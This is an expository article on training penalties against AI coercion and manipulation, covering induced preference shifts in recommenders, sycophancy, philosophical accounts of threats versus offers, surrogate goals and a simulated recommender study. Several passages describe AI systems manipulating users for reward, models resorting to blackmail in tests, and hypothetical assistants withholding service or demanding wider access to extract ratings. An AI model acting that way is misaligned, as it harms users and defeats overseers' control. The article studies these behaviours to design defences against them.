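# Anti-coercion loss functions: penalising harmful influence when training AI systems

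## What a penalty on harmful influence is

An anti-coercion loss function is a training objective that penalises an AI system for threatening, deceiving or otherwise improperly influencing people. The phrase is a description, not the name of an established method. Most existing work that fits the description targets manipulation or people's loss of options rather than threats.

To train these systems, a designer writes an objective, either a reward to increase or a loss to decrease, and an algorithm adjusts the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions or replies) to improve that score. Subtracting a penalty from a reward is equivalent to adding it to a loss. For many systems, the score comes from people. Some recommender systems, which pick the posts or videos a user sees next, learn from clicks and viewing time. Many chatbots learn from ratings, through reinforcement learning from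 human feedback (RLHF). People judge sample replies, a model learns to predict their approval, and training then adjusts the chatbot to maximise the predicted approval.

### Why changing the person can pay

A score that depends on a person can rise because the system serves that person better, or because the person has become easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that ordinary engagement metrics do not distinguish between the two. A recommender can increase engagement by shifting users towards tastes for which the platform may have more content, or towards strong tastes, which can produce more engagement than mild ones. Even if it completely overwrote a user's preferences, its score would stay high as long as the user kept clicking.

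*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example of this, in which a recommender can turn an invented user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob at first dislikes conspiracy content, so the first exposure scores −100. That exposure changes his preferences, and each later one scores +100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, two rounds of influence also total 0, and ten rounds total 800. A policy that maximises the total score, with each reaction judged by Bob's preferences at the time, will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two rounds, even though the original Bob would have refused.

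The arithmetic doesn't show that the conversion is bad. The numbers would be the same if the conspiracy videos were replaced by a language course that Bob hated in the first week and loved afterwards, which would be good teaching. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of such a problem may not determine which outcome is right. In their second invented case, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by holding her to her plan. Alice then ends up truly satisfied, and endorses an influence she might earlier have found horrifying.

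Real people also reward influence that does them no good. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. A single exchange with a sycophantic model made participants more certain that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Yet they trusted that model more and rated its answers higher. In the two experiments reported in an earlier preprint with the same title, the ratings were 9 per cent higher (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The experimenters did not train a model on those ratings, so their result shows that sycophancy raises ratings but not how much sycophancy such training would produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that RLHF "may reward models for manipulating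 users".

### The general form and its four choices

The remedy puts a price on the influence. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form for a neighbouring problem, that of keeping an agent from doing incidental damage while it carries out a task:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the state of the world, R_spec is the reward the designer specified, b is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and λ is a weight of zero or more. If the state includes what people believe, want and are free to do, the formula penalises influence by subtracting λ times the measured influence from the task reward.

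Suppose a designer counts one unit of influence for every round that leaves Bob in his altered condition. Ten rounds of conspiracy videos then score 800 − 10λ, and leaving him alone scores 0. The videos score 300 at λ = 50, 0 at λ = 80 and −200 at λ = 100, so leaving Bob alone scores higher only when λ is above 80.

Designing any such penalty means choosing what to measure, what baseline to compare it against, who or what does the measuring, and how much weight to give the result. Lindner and colleagues discuss the measure, the baseline and the weight. The choice of measurer needs separate treatment once people are involved, because no instrument can detect a belief the way a simulator can detect a broken vase.

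The amount of change an AI system causes is a poor measure of harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produces more waste but does no harm. A penalty on how much people change has the same defect. A program that chooses the order of a pupil's mathematics exercises is meant to change what the pupil believes, so a penalty on all influence would make it useless.

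The simplest baseline is the person as they were at the start, but people change anyway, and sometimes they should, such as when they read the news. Designers therefore often compare the outcome with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This baseline can also mislead, because if the system is already driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing means a crash. Lindner and colleagues regard the choice of a safe baseline for continuous tasks as an open problem.

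Human raters, a judge model (a model that scores another model's outputs) or a statistical model that infers users' preferences from their past choices can measure harmful influence. Any measurement errors become errors in the training objective. If the measure misses half of the ten rounds in which Bob is under influence, a weight of 100 no longer protects him, because conversion scores 800 − 500 = 300. Training may also steer a policy towards whatever the measure misses, and this problem grows with the amount of optimisation.

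The weight λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. If λ is too small, the harmful behaviour survives, and if it is too large, the system stops doing its job. Lindner and colleagues note that the useful range can be narrow. The common tuning method starts with a high λ and lowers it until the system does something useful, which they note can miss that range entirely. The right weight also depends on how long the interaction lasts. At λ = 70, converting Bob scores 20 less than the alternative over six rounds but 100 more over ten, so a penalty tuned on short conversations would be too weak in long ones. A penalty that works usually also reduces performance. In the simulated recommender of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, cumulative engagement was 7.49 without the penalty and 5.28 with it.

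### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and coercion

"Influence" includes many things that nobody wants to penalise. For example, a woman is buying a used car, and a friend shows her the repair records of two models. She picks the more reliable one. The friend has persuaded her with reasons she could weigh. A dealer who tells her that a car has had one owner, when it has had four, deceives her. Another dealer tells no lies, but he has noticed that she worries about her children, and he brings up road deaths whenever she asks about the price. He manipulates her by using her fear to bypass her judgement. A dealer who won't return the keys to her old car until she signs coerces her, because he has made refusing worse for her.

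Researchers distinguish persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion in different ways. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI agents that influence one another, classifies influence by how it works. It defines persuasion as supplying information, arguments or framings, deception as supplying false premises, and coercion as changing the target's incentives by threatening and imposing costs. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" more broadly, to cover both rational persuasion, which appeals to evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. It treats deception as a kind of manipulation and coercion as separate from persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models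 for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on the same scheme. These differences matter in training because someone has to write down what counts as harmful influence for the raters or the judge model.

Coercion differs from the rest in a way that affects the design of a penalty. As Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, explain, it leaves the victim's powers of reasoning intact. The car buyer knows exactly what the dealer with the keys is doing, and signing may be the rational thing for her to do. A detector that looks for hidden motives or faulty reasoning can therefore pass over a plain threat. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and a threat made openly for a stated purpose meets neither condition. (Telling a threat from a warning or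 a hard bargain takes a more exact analysis.)

In 2023 Carroll, Chan and colleagues observed that work on AI risk had paid less attention to algorithmic coercion than to manipulation. A year later El-Sayed and colleagues described the coercive capabilities of AI as largely hypothetical. Smith and colleagues knew of no earlier study devoted to coercion between AI agents, although they cite tests in which advanced models resorted to blackmail. Anyone who wants to penalise threats therefore has less research to draw on than someone who wants to penalise flattery.

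Real conversations also mix acceptable and harmful influence. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. A penalty on the whole session would discourage the good argument along with the shaming. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks do not yet reliably distinguish between beneficial support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation in AI agents.

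### What a training process can observe

Most designs target manipulation, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues characterise by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A training process records what the system did, what score it received and sometimes what the user did next. Only the incentive can be inspected fairly directly from these records. The other three features each need a proxy, a measurable stand-in.

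A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises its reward in training. Designers can look for such an incentive because they wrote the objective. One technique is to draw a causal influence diagram, a graph that links the system's decisions, the relevant parts of the world and the reward. If a path runs from a decision to the reward through the user's beliefs or preferences, the system has an incentive to control them. Drawing the right graph is difficult, and in 2023 Carroll, Chan and colleagues found no work that had done it for a language model. The objective also doesn't account for all manipulation, since a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data.

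A system may have an incentive to manipulate people and never act on it, because its training was too short or its data too thin. Intent separates systematic manipulation from manipulation by chance. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system when its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness. Some formal definitions depend on whether the action was at least as good as the alternatives according to the system's own model of the world, which is hard to access in a language model. Researchers can instead change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep influencing the person. A penalty may not need to take intent into account, because lowering the score of an accidentally manipulative reply is unfair to no one and may stop the reply from becoming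 a habit.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people is an unreliable way to measure it, because they misunderstand how recommenders work and because asking whether one changed them encourages them to say yes. Researchers could instead test how well users understand the system, on the theory that understanding leaves less room for hidden influence, but few users of a complex recommender would pass.

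On one definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. The training data contain only what happened when the system acted, so the designer has to estimate what would have happened otherwise and then judge which outcome is better. People can disagree about that judgement even when the influence is clear. For example, making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, largely through inertia. Some would call that a beneficial manipulation, while others object that it bypasses deliberation. Choosing a baseline can involve the same kind of judgement without making it explicit. A designer who treats whatever users would have become without the recommender as harmless has to accept that standard even if they would have grown more polarised when left alone.

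## How to tell coercion from offers, warnings and persuasion

To penalise threats, a designer has to tell the raters or the judge model what a threat is. Most philosophical work on that question goes back to an article that Robert Nozick published in 1969. Scott Anderson, another philosopher, summarises it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry. In his simplified version, a person P coerces a person Q into not doing something if and only if:

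1. P aims to keep Q from choosing to do it.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do it.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

For example, Maria and a colleague want the same promotion. He tells her that he will publish her medical records if she applies. She believes him and doesn't apply, because she wants to keep the records private. All six conditions hold. If a friend had instead talked her out of applying by describing the long hours, that would be persuasion. The third condition would fail because the friend wouldn't have said he would do anything to her.

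If Maria applies anyway, the fifth condition fails, and on Nozick's account her colleague has only attempted coercion. Most philosophers who have taken a position agree with him. The encyclopedia entry raises the concern that success and failure may differ only in the target's mood. Some authors therefore separate coercion, which succeeds, from coerciveness, a quality of the attempt. Designers of a training penalty have good reason to target coerciveness. If only successful threats were penalised, a system could threaten a hundred stubborn people without losing any reward, and training would not discourage it from threatening someone more timid.

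### Threats, offers and the baseline

Threats and offers can both take the form "P will do something if and only if Q does something." A robber who says "your money or your life" and a pharmaceutical company selling a life-saving drug both make a person's survival depend on payment. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the outcome Q likes less with a baseline, such as what normally happens. People who keep their wallets normally come to no harm, so the robber is making a threat because he would leave Q worse off than the baseline. A travel agent is making an offer because a customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday, which is what normally happens.

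A simple score makes this comparison explicit. It is an illustration only and does not come from the literature:

c = max(0, V₀ − V₁)

V₀ is the value to the target of refusing if P had made no proposal, and V₁ is the value of refusing once P has made it. A penalty would subtract λ · c from the system's reward, where c is the drop from V₀ to V₁. In Maria's case, refusing to give in to the threat means applying for the promotion. If the threat lowers the value of applying from 0 to −100, c is 100. If a company offers her a job elsewhere, turning it down leaves her where she was, so V₁ and c are both 0, however high the salary.

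Her colleague might also promise her money if she stays out of the race. Philosophers call this mixture of a threat and an offer a "throffer". If the money is worth 50 to her, accepting becomes more attractive, but refusing still leaves her 100 worse off, so c remains 100. The encyclopedia entry classes throffers as threats for the same reason. If the penalty were based on the average effect of the two branches, the colleague could reduce it by adding a bribe to his threat.

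The score depends on the baseline V₀, and Nozick's account of that baseline is ambiguous. He called it the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave-owner beats a slave every day. One day the owner proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some service. Let a beating be worth −10. On the expected baseline, the slave would have been beaten anyway, so V₀ and V₁ are both −10 and c is 0. On the moral baseline, nobody may beat him, so V₀ is 0 and c is 10.

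The expected baseline sometimes gives a more plausible answer than the moral baseline. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands a disagreeable task as well. Nozick regards this as a threat. If going without the drug is worth −30 to the addict relative to the usual sale, the expected baseline gives c = 30. On the moral baseline, the dealer should not supply the drug at all, so V₀ is −30 and c is 0.

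Nozick used whichever baseline the target prefers when the two differ. In the score, V₀ then becomes the higher of the two values, 10 for the slave and 30 for the addict. Michael Gorr went further and let the target's preferences decide the result in every case. The encyclopedia entry objects that people can want almost anything. A worker might want a salary without working, and on Gorr's view an employer who dismisses idle staff would then be coercing them. Users who rate a chatbot's replies could make a similar mistake by marking every unwelcome reply as coercive.

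Harry Frankfurt objected to the expected baseline because it turns an ordinary price rise into a threat. A teaching handout, *Coercion* (2026), calls his alternative the "subtraction baseline", meaning what is left when the proposal is taken away. V₀ follows this idea but doesn't settle exactly what to take away. Suppose a loaf is worth 18 lira to a customer, and the baker raises the price from 10 to 15. If taking away the new proposal restores the old price, the customer could gain 8 lira by buying the loaf, so c is 8. If it removes the baker's offer altogether, c is 0.

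The expected baseline has a more serious weakness in training, because a system can change what is normal. Zimmerman discusses a dictator who removes all his subjects' civil rights and then returns them one at a time in exchange for unpleasant tasks. Each proposal is an offer when measured against the situation just before it. Similarly, an assistant could delay a user's messages for a week and then offer to speed them up in return for a good rating, and c would be 0 if the baseline were that week's delayed service.

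### Replies to Nozick

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion treats as the current standard, uses a moral baseline and adds a second test. P threatens Q if he will leave her worse off than she ought to be if she refuses, which often means violating her rights. The threat coerces her only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but the same threat might not excuse a murder. The entry's *Notes to Coercion* add that Wertheimer accepted several baselines for different purposes, and that the moral one matters for deciding when coercion is wrong or reduces the victim's responsibility.

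On this view, the designer needs an account of people's rights before the score can be computed. The notes give the example of a passer-by who sees someone drowning and demands an exorbitant sum for an easy rescue. The passer-by is making a threat if refusing to help would violate that person's rights; otherwise, he can ask for any sum without coercing anyone.

A moral baseline can also miss blackmail. Suppose Maria has lied about her qualifications, and her colleague has every right to report it. If he owes her no silence, V₀ is −100, and his threat to report her unless she withdraws scores 0. If the baseline were instead what he would have done without hoping to gain from her, and he would have kept quiet, the threat would score 100. The encyclopedia entry cites Stephen White's explanation that such threats can still be wrong because the blackmailer makes the victim responsible for preventing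 something that should not be her responsibility. A penalty that excused every threat to do something permissible would therefore miss some blackmail.

Zimmerman wants an account of coercion that doesn't depend on a prior moral judgement. People argue about whether low wages are coercive because they think coercion would count against the employer. If they must first establish that the employer wrongs the worker, they learn nothing new by calling the wages coercive. He therefore keeps the expected baseline, accepts that the slave-owner is making an offer, and argues that some offers coerce. An offer is coercive when the target would strongly prefer a different and feasible starting position, and the person making the offer actively prevents her from having it.

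Zimmerman illustrates this with two factory owners on an island. The first kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the beach and then offers him a bad job that will keep him from starving. The second finds the man there and makes the same offer. Let starving be worth −100 and the man's prospects on the mainland 50. On the expected baseline both offers score 0, because the man was starving before either offer. Zimmerman holds that only the kidnapper coerces him. Without the kidnapping, the man could have refused the job and kept his mainland prospects, so c for the kidnapper is 50 − (−100) = 150. The second owner still scores 0, though he may be exploiting the man.

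In one respect, this test suits a training process better than Wertheimer's, because a log can show whether the system itself took away the user's alternatives but not what people owe one another. The assistant that delays messages in order to sell faster delivery would also count as coercive under this test. Some cases remain unclear. Zimmerman is inclined to say that a trader who corners the market in penicillin and charges an outrageous price coerces his customers, while one whose competitors' stocks are destroyed by accident only exploits them. He also thinks that intention sometimes matters. In his view, a prosecutor who brings a serious charge only to scare a suspect into a plea bargain coerces him, but a prosecutor who brings it because he can prove the charge doesn't. Zimmerman is unsure whether an owner coerces a thief by taking back a stolen car and then offering it to him in return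 for a favour.

Zimmerman also requires a minimum amount of pressure. The target must be considerably better off giving in than refusing, by at least some threshold n:

u(gives in, no harm) − u(refuses, harm) ≥ n

A robber who demands money on pain of death clears any reasonable threshold, while one who threatens to tie the victim's shoelaces together does not. Zimmerman has no firm view about a man who demands $199 and threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer. The difference there is $1, while c is $200 because it ignores what the victim loses by giving in. Zimmerman's difference makes sense as a test of whether someone had to comply, but it would be a bad penalty because a system could lower it by demanding more. If Maria's colleague demands something that leaves her 10 worse off, the difference is 90, but if his demand leaves her 95 worse off, the difference is 5.

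Joel Feinberg judges coercion mainly by the pressure on the target. He also asks whether the coercer has taken control of the target's options, so that she cannot both refuse and escape the consequence. He avoids using a baseline by asking how frightening and unwelcome the target herself finds the choice. According to the encyclopedia entry, this has some strange results. Someone with a dire fear of being patted on the back could be coerced by the threat of a pat, and an extremely tempting offer could also be coercive.

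His example of the lecherous millionaire shows why someone might accept those results. A rich man propositions a woman in desperate financial straits. He did nothing to cause her poverty, and if she refuses, she is no worse off than before. If her situation is worth −80, V₀ and V₁ are both −80 and c is 0. Zimmerman's prevention test doesn't catch the millionaire either. The encyclopedia's notes report that Feinberg was still willing to call the proposal coercive. A rough measure of pressure, how much she gains by giving in, supports him. If accepting is worth −20 to her, she gains 60. But a comfortable person who gets a job offer worth 60 has just as much to gain. Penalising that gain would discourage generous offers along with predatory ones, so a designer who wants to protect people in desperate need probably has to treat exploitation as a separate harm.

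In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) criticises this line of work as a "pressure" approach, because it identifies coercion with the pressure that threats put on someone's will. He focuses instead on the coercer's power to enforce decisions about what other people do, through force, violence and threats of them. On his view, force can coerce without any proposal, and long-standing threats such as the criminal law can coerce even when nobody can say which particular actions they changed.

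His approach exposes a gap in c. A system that could withdraw Maria's application without asking her would not need to threaten her, and c would not apply because there would be no proposal for her to refuse. A penalty on threats alone might therefore push a capable system towards acting directly, which leaves people with even less choice. The designer would also need to penalise such actions or deny the system the access that makes them possible.

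### Threats that work, bluffs and warnings

A person whose threat works never has to carry it out. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, notes that kidnappers who have to carry out their threats have often failed in their goals. A penalty based on recorded harm would therefore favour the most effective coercers. Suppose two systems each threaten 100 people with a loss of 100. The first gets its way 99 times and carries out its threat once, causing a total loss of 100. The second gets its way 50 times and carries out its threat 50 times, causing a total loss of 5,000. But c adds up to 10,000 for both systems, because it includes the threatened losses that never occurred. To calculate c, someone has to estimate what would have happened to the people who gave in if they had refused.

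That estimate can fail when the system is bluffing. Suppose Maria's colleague has never seen her medical records. Nothing would happen if she applied, so the real value of refusing him has not changed and c is 0, but she still stays out of the race. A second handout from the same course, also titled *Coercion* (2026), reports that Nozick treated successful bluffs as coercion, even though the victim was free to act.

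The designer could instead calculate c from what the target believes. This catches the bluff but also penalises honest warnings. If a friend discovers that the colleague really does plan to publish the records, and tells Maria, her estimate of how well applying would turn out falls by 100, even though the warning helps her. Even ordinary persuasion can produce a positive score, since an accurate description of the long hours may make applying look worse.

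Anderson's treatment of bluffs suggests a way to separate these cases. He argues that a bluff resembles robbery, while a false warning about someone else resembles fraud. Someone who credibly but falsely says he will attack you may be guilty of assault. If he falsely says that a third person will attack you, he has deceived you, but it is not clear that he has committed a crime against you. The difference is whose conduct the speaker describes, so a judge model could score the loss that a speaker says he will impose himself. The table below compares the three measures, using illustrative values for how much worse applying becomes.

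| What Maria hears | Real loss the speaker adds | Loss she now expects | Loss the speaker says he will impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her colleague threatens to publish her records and means it | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Her colleague makes the same threat as a bluff | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A friend truthfully warns her about the colleague | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A friend invents the colleague's plan | 0 | 100 | 0 |
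| A friend accurately describes the long hours | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The last column separates threats from warnings about other people, but it depends on an explicit announcement. It also leaves the invented plan to be covered by a penalty on deception. According to the encyclopedia entry, someone whose power and wishes are well known can get his way without many overt threats. If the colleague has published other people's records before, he may only need to mention that he hopes Maria won't apply.

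A statement about what the speaker will do can also be an honest warning. The handout on Nozick describes several versions of a case where an employer tells workers that the firm will close if they vote for a union. If the employer would rather keep the firm open but commits to closing it to deter them, the announcement is a threat. If he would prefer to close it anyway and only wants them to know, it is a warning. In the disputed version, he sincerely prefers to close but also wants to influence the vote. Nozick's key question is whether the employer decided to close partly because this would make a vote for the union less attractive.

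The words can be identical in every version, so a judge model cannot tell from the text alone which one is coercive. The score depends on what the employer would have done otherwise. If he would have closed the firm even with nobody to deter, V₀ already includes the closure and c is 0. When the speaker is an AI system, researchers can test this by rerunning the same situation with nobody for the system to deter and checking whether it still takes the harmful action.

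### Conditional help and the freedom to go elsewhere

AI assistants often attach conditions to their help, sometimes for good reason. Suppose a user asks an assistant to search a website for security weaknesses, and the assistant says it will not help unless she confirms she has the owner's permission. If the help is worth 20 to her and the assistant usually gives it without asking, V₀ is 20 and V₁ is 0, so c is 20. The score would be the same if the assistant demanded a five-star rating first, so a penalty that uses the expected baseline would discourage the safety check as strongly as the demand for a rating.

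The moral baseline separates the permission request from the demand for a rating. Nobody owes the user help with testing a site that she may have no right to test, so V₀ is 0 and the permission request scores 0. If she has paid for legitimate help, the assistant's provider owes it to her, and demanding a rating in exchange scores 20. The designer could avoid the wider moral questions by listing the conditions the assistant may set, such as proof of permission or age, and treating only other conditions as possible threats.

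Nozick considered a listener who says he will turn off his hearing aid if the other person says another word. According to the handout, he did not think this was coercion, because the talker loses his audience but is otherwise no worse off. An assistant that will stop replying if a user keeps insulting it seems comparable, at least when the user doesn't depend on the answer. It would be different if an assistant moved half of a company's files to a new server and then refused to move the rest without wider access, because the company would be worse off than if the work had never begun. If the half-finished move leaves the company 50 worse off, c is 50 even when the baseline is no help at all.

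The user's alternatives also affect the score. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat because its developer's rules forbid it. They argue that this does not coerce users who can easily buy the meat themselves or use another assistant, just as a vegan supermarket does not coerce its customers. The assistant could coerce users if it had become the standard way to shop and avoiding it would leave them much worse off. If the meat is worth 10 to a user and switching assistants loses her 1, she can switch and still have 9, so c is 1. If she has no other way to buy the meat, she loses all 10, so c is 10.

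Steingrüber and Baum use "coercion" more broadly than Nozick does, for a power to restrict people's freedom to act as they desire. They also regard the people who set the assistant's rules as the primary coercers, and the assistant as their means. A penalty written by those same people would be a weak safeguard against this. Steingrüber and Baum suggest making sure that several differently aligned systems are always available, but the record of one conversation will not show whether that is true. (Some proposed training objectives try to measure the options that people have left.)

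Being able to switch systems removes coercion only when the threat is to withdraw the service. Maria could stop using an assistant that threatened to publish her records, but it could still publish them. Joan McGregor's conditions for coercive bargaining power, described in the encyclopedia entry, include that the weaker party depends on the stronger, for instance because nobody else will deal with her, and that the stronger party can influence whether she suffers some serious harm. Competition between assistants reduces the dependence, but an assistant can still do harm with information or access it already has.

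### How AI researchers define and label threats

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition close to Nozick's to study threats against an AI agent that acts for someone else. The threatener announces that unless the agent gives something up, she will harm the person it represents, in a way she would otherwise have no interest in doing. The last condition rules out the employer who would close his firm anyway.

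Surrogate goals are meant to make threats less harmful to the person behind the agent. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless his agent withdraws from a market. Bob can give the agent a "surrogate goal" of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money, and make it care about that exactly as much as it cares about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she carries out her threat, Bob loses nothing.

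To test this, Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 scenarios. Each has a default threat, which would harm the person the agent represents, a surrogate threat, which would cost the threatener the same amount, and a pointless threat, which would affect neither the original goals nor the surrogate goal. Separate scenarios involve burning money without any threat, to check that the agent does not pursue its surrogate goal when nobody is threatening it. In one method, a model decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, translates it into the corresponding default threat, and responds to the translation in a fresh context. Both this method and fine-tuning (further training on examples) made the agent's reactions to surrogate and default threats match much more closely than simple instructions did.

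The surrogate threat shows that c also depends on whose values are used to calculate it. If Alice's advertisements would leave Bob 100 worse off, the default threat scores 100. The surrogate threat, to burn money, scores 0 by Bob's values but 100 by his agent's, because the agent has learned to treat it like the default threat. A pointless threat scores 0 by both. These categories are easy to separate because the researchers designed the scenarios around them. The researchers train the agent that receives threats, and a penalty on the agent that makes them would have to handle less clear cases, including bluffs and announcements with mixed motives.

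Smith and colleagues' study of influence between AI agents defines coercion as a change in incentives that leads the target to change its behaviour to avoid or minimise negative consequences. This definition does not assume that an AI agent can suffer, because another agent can interfere with its tasks and the tools it depends on. In the study's oversight tests, instructions to coerce raised approval rates less than instructions to persuade or deceive, and the approving agents never gave the threats as their reason. A judge model that looked for Nozick's sixth condition in those stated reasons would therefore find no coercion, so it would have to score the threats themselves.

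## A recommender penalised for changing its users' preferences

A recommender can change what people want without threatening them or proposing anything, so a penalty on threats would not affect it. The designer has to measure the change in the person instead. In an early simulation study in 2022, Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender whose score fell when users' tastes departed from the few patterns of change the researchers trusted.

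In the simulation, every item and every user's preference is a direction on a circle, such as 130°. A user's engagement with the item she picks is the cosine of the angle between the item and her preference. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In each round, the recommender shows a selection of items, the user picks one, and her preference may then move.

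### Learning how preferences change from past choices

A platform's records contain what the system showed and what the user picked, but not what she wanted. To get from one to the other, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model, a rule that links preferences to picks. In theirs, the chance that a user with preference u picks item x is

P(x) ∝ (share of x in the selection) · e^(β · engagement)

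where β sets how consistently she picks what she likes. Suppose a selection contains equal numbers of two items, one worth 1 to her and the other worth 0. At β = 1 she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and at β = 4 she picks it 98 per cent of the time.

A neural network then takes a user's history as input and estimates her next preference as a set of probabilities. The choice model converts this estimate into a prediction of her next pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit users' actual picks. The network thus learns how preferences change without observing them directly.

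To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers simulate its interactions with a user. In each round, the recommender chooses a selection of items, and the researchers sample the user's pick from the network's prediction and add both to her history. Averaging many runs lets them forecast how the recommender would change users' preferences before anyone deploys it. Two further networks estimate a user's initial preferences and how they would have developed if she had used a different recommender from the first round. The penalty needs this last estimate because it compares each user's preferences with those she would otherwise have developed.

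The researchers simulated 10,000 histories of ten rounds each, using 7,500 for training and 2,500 for validation. On the validation histories, the network estimated preferences about as well as an exact calculation that used full knowledge of how the simulated users worked. However, the data were favourable, because the recommenders that generated the histories chose largely at random, much like the random feed later used as a baseline. The researchers set them up this way to imitate a platform that had already tried something close to the safe policy. A platform whose records all come from feeds that maximise engagement would have less to learn from.

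The choice model is harder to check. If a user picks cookery over football 73 per cent of the time, the formula fits equally well with a difference in engagement of 1 and β = 1, or a difference of 0.5 and β = 2. Her picks alone therefore don't show whether she cares more about cookery or clicks more consistently. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can produce the same picks. When they gave the network a moderately wrong choice model, its estimates stayed close to the exact calculation, but larger errors made them worse. The wrong model also predicted picks less accurately, which a real platform could notice. Their simulated users had to pick something in every round, whereas real users can close the app.

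### Safe shifts and the penalised objective

Carroll and colleagues name a few ways in which preferences might develop that they consider fairly safe, call these "safe shifts", and penalise departures from them, without trying to define a bad change. In one safe shift, the user keeps the preferences she started with. The other is "natural preference shifts", ideally the changes a person would undergo if she could see all the available content and had full control over what she came to like. Since nobody has data on such a person, they substitute the preferences the user would develop if a recommender showed her random content.

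They measure the distance from a safe shift through engagement. For each item a user picks, they take her engagement under her actual preferences and subtract the engagement that the same item would have produced under the safe ones. The training objective adds up the following score over all rounds:

r(now) − ν₁ · [r(now) − r(start)] − ν₂ · [r(now) − r(random)]

Here r(now) is engagement under the user's current preferences, r(start) is engagement with the same item under her initial preferences, and r(random) is engagement under the preferences she would have had with a random feed. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ play the part of λ in the general formula. Collecting the terms gives

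(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) · r(now) + ν₁ · r(start) + ν₂ · r(random)

In the experiments, both weights were one third, so all three terms counted equally. With these weights, the recommender does best by showing items that suit the user as she is, as she was and as she would have been under a random feed.

Suppose a user's preferences start at 130° and a random feed would have moved them to 80°. If the recommender moves them to 270° and shows her matching items, each pick scores 1 under her current preferences, −0.77 under her initial ones and −0.98 under the random-feed ones, for a total of −0.75. If her preferences stay at 130° and she gets matching items, each pick scores 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64, although engagement alone is 1 in both cases.

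This measure only counts changes in how much a user likes the items she picks. If she loses all interest in local news but picks only cookery videos, which she likes as much as before, the penalty is 0.

### What the simulation found

The simulated users' preferences began near 130° and tended to shift towards those the users expected their feed to satisfy. The researchers designed users to choose more consistently when their preferences were around 80°, and most consistently around 270°, so a recommender could get the most engagement by moving users to 270°. Under a random feed, users mostly drifted the other way. A recommender trained only on long-term engagement drove them into one narrow region far from where they had started. The researchers chose a setting that rewarded this, so the result does not show how often it happens on real platforms.

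The table gives total engagement per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. "Short-sighted" recommenders consider only the current round. The first four trained directly on the simulated users, which the researchers call "oracle training", and the last two trained on the learned user model. All six were then scored against the users' true preferences. (The published totals differ from the sums of the rows by a few hundredths.)

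| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-term, no penalty, learned model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
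| Long-term, penalty, learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

With oracle training, the penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by almost 30 per cent. That left it with less engagement than the short-sighted recommender had without a penalty, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. A company that sells advertising might not accept a loss of that size.

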